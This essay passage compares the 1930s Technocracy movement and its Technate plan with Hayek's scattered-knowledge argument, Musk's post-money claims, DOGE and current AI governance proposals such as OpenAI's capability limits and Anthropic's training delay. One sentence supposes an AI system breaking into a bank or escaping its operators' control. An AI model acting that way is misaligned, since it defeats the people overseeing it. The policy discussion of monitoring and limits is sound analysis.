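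Hayek's point about scattered knowledge is more open to doubt now. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens it because AI can turn what a person on the spot knows into data that a company can copy and move, and can process far more of that data than any human manager. Their mathematical model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. As long as a manager's knowledge stays in his head, the business does better if he owns the café, because he then has more reason to keep learning what the neighbourhood likes.

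If AI gives headquarters the same knowledge, the gains from coordination can outweigh this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write λ for the factor by which coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α for the fraction of the uncoordinated return that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to do better when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, that threshold is 1.6.

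Their example from business is the retailer Walmart, whose central systems can collect more information about local tastes from its tills than a shopkeeper once had. This resembles Hubbert's control room. But Walmart buys at market prices and can see how its customers respond when a price changes. Its success is good evidence that a central office can now handle consumption records on a huge scale, but not that it could manage without prices.

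The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts even the conclusion about firms. Headquarters already has much of a franchise's know-how, such as marketing and managing supplies, and AI could pass it to the café owner, who might then do without the franchise. Goldfarb also has reservations about drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of a firm. These seem right, since a model of who should own a café doesn't address how to weigh violins against tools.

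Daron Acemoglu (2023), another economist, went further in a column that the newspaper Addis Fortune also carried. He pointed out that Hayek cared about how people create information as well as how they use it, and concluded that even an all-powerful language model could not handle knowledge that never enters the statistics. This is probably too strong, because AI can now record much that statisticians never could. But AI still has to get the information from somewhere. People often do not know what they would give up for a violin until they have to choose, and a planner who makes them choose is charging them a price for the violin.

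### Musk and Khosla on the end of money

Elon Musk has made two similar claims about money and energy. He told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that "energy is the true currency", according to the automatic transcript on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*. He was discussing the Culture novels, science fiction set in a far future where people have no money and can have almost anything they want. He said that some currencies based on physics would remain even there, because no government can create energy by passing a law, and he gave the same reason for saying that Bitcoin is based on energy.

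In July 2026, Musk told *The Economist* that by 2036 AI and robots would produce more goods and services than people could consume, so money would no longer matter (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*). This is very close to Hubbert's belief that production could exceed what people were able to consume.

Musk did not mention the rest of their programme in these statements, including equal allotments, public control of industry and an end to private ownership. Bitcoin is also nearly the opposite of an energy certificate. Its owner can save it, sell it or give it away, so Hubbert would have called it money.

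Adding robots does not strengthen the shared premise. Lichtenberg also quotes Musk's earlier description of wages as "a database for labor allocation", which would have no use once machines did the work. Hayek, too, thought of prices as a store of information, but prices help allocate land, materials and electricity as well as labour. If robots did every job, someone would still have to decide which of them built houses and which built data centres. If electricity were the limit, the robots' owners would bid against one another for it, and whatever they bid with would be money. Musk also predicted that falling prices would be the main economic problem of the period, which can be true only while people still use money.

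The investor Vinod Khosla accepted the prediction with one condition. He wrote that money would not matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". He linked to a 2024 essay in which he had warned that AI could enrich a small elite and leave everyone else insecure unless governments intervened. Both men have a great deal of money in AI, as Lichtenberg notes, and have reason to talk up what it will produce. Khosla at least raised the question of who would get the goods, which the Technocrats had answered with equal shares.

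Khosla's own answer is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. People would spend it at ordinary prices, so a violin could still cost more than a chair. But a government would have to raise the money, presumably by taxing the owners of the machines, and he does not predict that any government will do so.

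## Government by engineers and the comparison with the AI industry

Energy accounting would have given great power to whoever drew up the budget. Technocracy Incorporated wanted technical experts to draw it up, in a continental state it called the Technate, where ordinary citizens would have had no vote.

### How the Technate would work

Howard Scott set out the Technate's borders in a July 1940 list, which later editions of the *Technocracy Study Course* reprinted. The territory ran from Alaska and Greenland to Colombia and Venezuela and included the Caribbean islands and Hawaii. About 195 million people lived there, a third of them outside the United States. Scott justified the borders on grounds of defence and "operational necessity". M. King Hubbert also wanted to abolish the existing states and provinces because he considered their irregular shapes a "hodge-podge". He would have divided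 the continent along lines of latitude and longitude, putting New York City in division 7340.

Most of the government would consist of industrial and service departments, which Hubbert called Functional Sequences. He expected 50 to 100 of them, including transport, farming, steel, education and public health. Five special departments would handle research, the armed forces, foreign relations, regional coordination and "Social Relations", which would replace the courts. Social Relations staff would settle disputes by "the most impersonal and scientific methods available", without juries or opposing lawyers, and would help direct a single continent-wide police force.

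The heads of all these departments would form the Continental Control, a body of about 100 people. When a department head retired, the officers ranked just below him, who owed their own jobs to their superiors, would nominate candidates from the department, and the Continental Control would choose one. The Continental Control would also choose the chief executive, the Continental Director, from among its members. It could veto his decisions or dismiss him only by a two-thirds majority, so on a body of 100, the support of 34 members would be enough to prevent either. Unless dismissed, he would serve until he retired, at 45 on Hubbert's timetable.

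Hubbert did see one safeguard in this design. The directors would have to carry out their own decisions, which he thought would discourage foolish ones.

Scott denied that this amounted to dictatorship. In The Technocrats Magazine (1933) he defined technocracy as "government by science" and said the word had "no connotation of dictatorship by the technician". But The Technocrat (1937), another of the movement's magazines, also ruled out all "imported political philosophies including Democracy".

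### Streetcars and telephones

Scott made his case for engineers with a story about streetcars. In 1921 a reporter from the *New York World* asked him whether he would have to change human nature first. Scott replied that passengers used to ride on the dangerous open platforms at the ends of streetcars, and that signs, ordinances and policemen did not stop them. Then engineers built cars without platforms. *Technological parables and iconic illustrations* (Johnston 2017) found that Scott was still telling the story in the late 1950s, ending it with "stand on it if you can". He also liked to describe a factory press that would not run while a worker's hand was inside it.

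Johnston questions how much credit public-spirited engineers deserve for safer streetcars. Still, redesigning a machine often works better than punishing the people who use it. For example, a press that cannot crush a hand is safer than one with a warning sign.

The streetcar was an easy case, though, because nobody wanted passengers to fall under the wheels. If they were standing on the platform because the car was full, removing it would leave them at the stop, and someone would have to decide whether to run more cars and whether to pay for them out of fares or taxes. Engineers could work out the cost of each option, but they have no special knowledge of who ought to pay. Even in Scott's version, the authorities had decided to keep people off the platforms before the engineers found a way to do it, and the Technate would have abolished those authorities.

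Hubbert modeled the whole government on the Bell Telephone system, which employed about 300,000 people to build and run its equipment. People who understood a job appointed someone to do it, without an election, and moved him if he could not do it. Engineers chose circuits by experiment, since a circuit that violates the laws of electricity will fail even if the chief engineer orders its use. Hubbert left out the shareholders and financial officers because he thought the telephones would work perfectly well without them.

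This is a good argument for letting engineers run a telephone system, where incompetence shows up quickly because calls fail to connect. The Technate's energy budget had no comparable test. If the Continental Control had built more steel plants and fewer hospitals, all of them might have run perfectly, and the public could still have thought it had made the wrong choice. The public would have had no way to replace the people who made it.

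Hubbert's account of promotion was also less technical than the telephone example suggests. He wanted the people giving orders to be the type who would take charge spontaneously, and such people may know very little about the technical work. He compared this way of choosing leaders to "peck-rights", the order of dominance among animals.

### Haldeman and Musk

Lepore connects this plan with Elon Musk partly through his grandfather Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor who lost his Saskatchewan farm during the Depression and then led the movement in Canada. Lepore sees many of Haldeman's ideas in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), through which Musk cut federal jobs and programmes in 2025. The Technocrats, too, wanted to close overlapping agencies, and one of them thought 90 per cent of the courts could be abolished.

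The family connection is weak evidence of influence. Haldeman died in a plane crash in January 1974, when Musk was two. Any influence must therefore have been indirect, as the historian Quinn Slobodian concluded in Chicago Booth's 2026 podcast *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism*. Slobodian, who wrote the book *Muskism* with Ben Tarnoff, finds the two men's thinking "uncannily similar" but prefers to call this an "elective affinity", meaning that Musk may have been drawn to the same sort of ideas without inheriting them.

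Lepore does suggest that Haldeman could have influenced Musk indirectly. Musk stayed with relatives in Saskatchewan in 1989, and not long afterwards an uncle wrote an article praising Haldeman as a political economist of international stature. Musk probably heard a good deal about his grandfather, but that doesn't show that his politics came from Haldeman. One of Lepore's closest parallels, Haldeman's call for a "watchdog financial agency" to fight government waste, also has little to do with Technocracy. He made it during his years in South Africa, after he had left the movement and chaired the Social Credit Party.

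Lepore's essay mostly claims a resemblance. WBUR's *New ideas or a revival of his grandfather's discredited movement?* (2025), a short notice for a radio interview with her, goes further and attributes much of Musk's philosophy to Haldeman.

In *Technocracy 2.0* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2026), Anton Cebalo makes the comparison without relying on the family. He argues that technology executives, perhaps without having heard of the Technocrats, have revived the belief that society "can and should be counted, measured, and directed mathematically". His main example is Palantir, which supplies data systems to the American military and to the immigration and tax authorities. He also cites the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible.

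Measurement alone is too common to establish a similarity, since every government that takes a census does some. The Technocrats were unusual in believing that measurement would make elections unnecessary. Thiel is closer to them in his hostility to democracy, but by Cebalo's account he wanted entrepreneurs to escape politics, whereas Scott wanted engineers to replace it.

### Ownership, skill, data and power

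The comparison is weakest on ownership. The Technocrats wanted to end private ownership of industry. Dafydd Townley, who teaches international security at the University of Portsmouth, points out that Musk's businesses depend on private enterprise and that the Trump administration has no wish to abolish money. Slobodian estimates that Musk's AI company spends a billion dollars a month, which it could hardly do without investors. Hubbert would have considered those investors, like Bell's shareholders, unnecessary to industry.

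The present-day companies have far more technical skill than Scott and his followers, few of whom were engineers. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has cut the cost of putting a given mass into orbit by more than 90 per cent, according to Slobodian, a critic of Musk. But skill with rockets did not carry over to government, and Cebalo notes that Musk left Washington without achieving the savings he had promised.

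The Technocrats also had far less information than their plan required, whereas DOGE worked with records the government already held. According to Slobodian in *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (2026), a podcast with Tarnoff and the host Jon Bateman, DOGE digitised paper files and linked databases that agencies had kept apart, partly to find immigrants for deportation. A government could now keep much of the record of purchases that Hubbert imagined, so a lack of data may no longer rule out such a plan.

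The routes to power are different too. Scott had no workable plan for taking power, as Akin noted, and mostly waited for the Price System to fail. Musk entered government because an elected president invited him, and he claimed a popular mandate, telling reporters that "the people voted for major government reform". A president can also dismiss someone in Musk's position, whereas no voter or politician could have dismissed the Continental Director.

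But a company can keep its influence after its owner leaves office. Slobodian says SpaceX now provides almost all of the American government's launch capacity. He and Tarnoff call this kind of relationship "state symbiosis", because the company needs public contracts and the government comes to need the company. If officials have no other way to launch a satellite, they have to bargain with Musk whether or not he has a post in Washington, whereas Scott never controlled anything a government needed.

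### Weyl's case against technocracy and Bateman's reply

Much of this comparison assumes that rule by experts would be bad even if the experts were competent. The economist Glen Weyl (2019) argued in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* that this might be true because experts have to simplify the world to analyse it, and what they leave out tends to reflect their own narrow experience. People outside the profession often notice the gap first. But technocrats accept information from the public only in forms that fit their models, such as votes, survey answers or purchases, and people cannot use these to raise an objection that the designers did not foresee. If the public can judge only the final results, no one can correct a mistake until it has done damage.

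Weyl supports this by pointing out that experts try to persuade one another with papers and seminar arguments rather than "likes" or market demand, so they must know how much those signals leave out.

One of his examples is Brasília, the capital that planners built from scratch in the mid-twentieth century. It looked impressive from the air, but it was soon congested, and its huge open spaces were empty. Another is the famine in Soviet Ukraine in the early 1930s, when Stalin's circle dismissed early warnings as sabotage and punished the people who brought them. The famine fits his argument less well, because a dictator who punishes bad news would be dangerous with or without experts, and historians still dispute how far Stalin intended the deaths.

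Weyl's argument overlaps with Friedrich Hayek's point about scattered knowledge, but Weyl does not think prices solve the problem, because he counts market demand among the signals that leave too much out. He wants experts to give up some efficiency and build systems that outsiders can understand and criticise. The Technate would have done badly by this standard. A patient's purchases could have shown that he wanted more medicine, but not that the hospital was treating him badly.

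Weyl applies the same reasoning to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He compares it to asking how to make a brilliant dictator serve the public, when he thinks it would be better not to have a dictator. He would rather build institutions that stop any small group, or any AI, from holding so much power. His argument seems a good reason to want such institutions but a weaker reason to neglect alignment, because an AI system with badly chosen goals could do harm even if its owners had little power over anyone else.

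Slobodian's broader objection to technocracy is that anyone who runs a society like a factory floor will get inhumane results, whatever the goal. Tesla made electric cars cheaper, he says, partly by being ruthless with its workers. Bateman challenged this view by pointing to the American writers Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who want liberals to cut costs and remove the obstacles that stop governments from building things. He then imagined a progressive president, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who took office with a mandate to expand the welfare state and found Congress obstructive and the civil service slow. She might well be tempted, he suggested, to create a DOGE of her own, with linked databases and loyal staff in every agency.

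The co-authors gave rather different replies. Tarnoff thought a government could put some of the same technology to other uses if it stopped trying to run like a business. Slobodian accepted that digitisation could serve many purposes but would not use highly centralised databases even for good ends. He wanted to spread ownership and decision-making more widely, for example through data cooperatives.

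Bateman seems right about efficiency itself. An office that pays unemployment benefit in a week is no less democratic than one that takes three months, and slow government is hardest on the people who depend on it. But his imaginary president also wants a DOGE because Congress is in her way. Using loyal staff to get around an elected legislature would be a problem whether or not it made government faster.

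### Advisers, companies and software

Technical experts can have very different amounts of power. When they advise an elected government, ministers can reject the advice, and voters can remove the ministers. Harold Loeb's 1934 federal survey of American industry worked this way. Weyl's worry about blind spots still applies, but people outside the profession have a regular chance to address them.

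Voters have less control when companies make decisions that affect everyone. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the systems do.

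Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between at each step, so a lower score is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Like the Technocrats' energy units, perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that engineers can calculate. But it does not directly measure what the public presumably cares about, such as whether an AI system could break into a bank or escape its operators' control.

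The proposal is in one respect the opposite of Scott's, because he wanted experts to have complete authority, whereas Altman and Brockman want their own industry to accept restraints. They say that society must decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reports an earlier statement, written with Ilya Sutskever, in which they similarly wanted the public to set the limits democratically.

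However, the new proposal did not specify the first limit, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it. Until a legislature settles these questions, the companies will have to, and they already make some decisions of this kind. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on the same day Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This wait may be sensible, but the company chose its length and could presumably change it.

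Many people in the industry do not want to decide alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a statement in which employees asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI down. OpenAI has also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. These requests are hard to reconcile with a wish for rule by engineers. They would be easier to doubt if the same companies opposed laws that would give a government the power to slow or stop development.

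Software can also make a decision itself, at least in name. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and said it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had started as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website. Although Diella had the title of minister, the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the system, so an elected politician was still legally in charge.

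If Diella did choose the winning bids, much would depend on who wrote the criteria and whether a losing company could see the reasons and appeal to a person. An official who takes a bribe breaks the law and can be punished in court. If a programmer wrote criteria that only one company could meet, the software could apply them to every bidder without error and still award the contract to the company he favoured.
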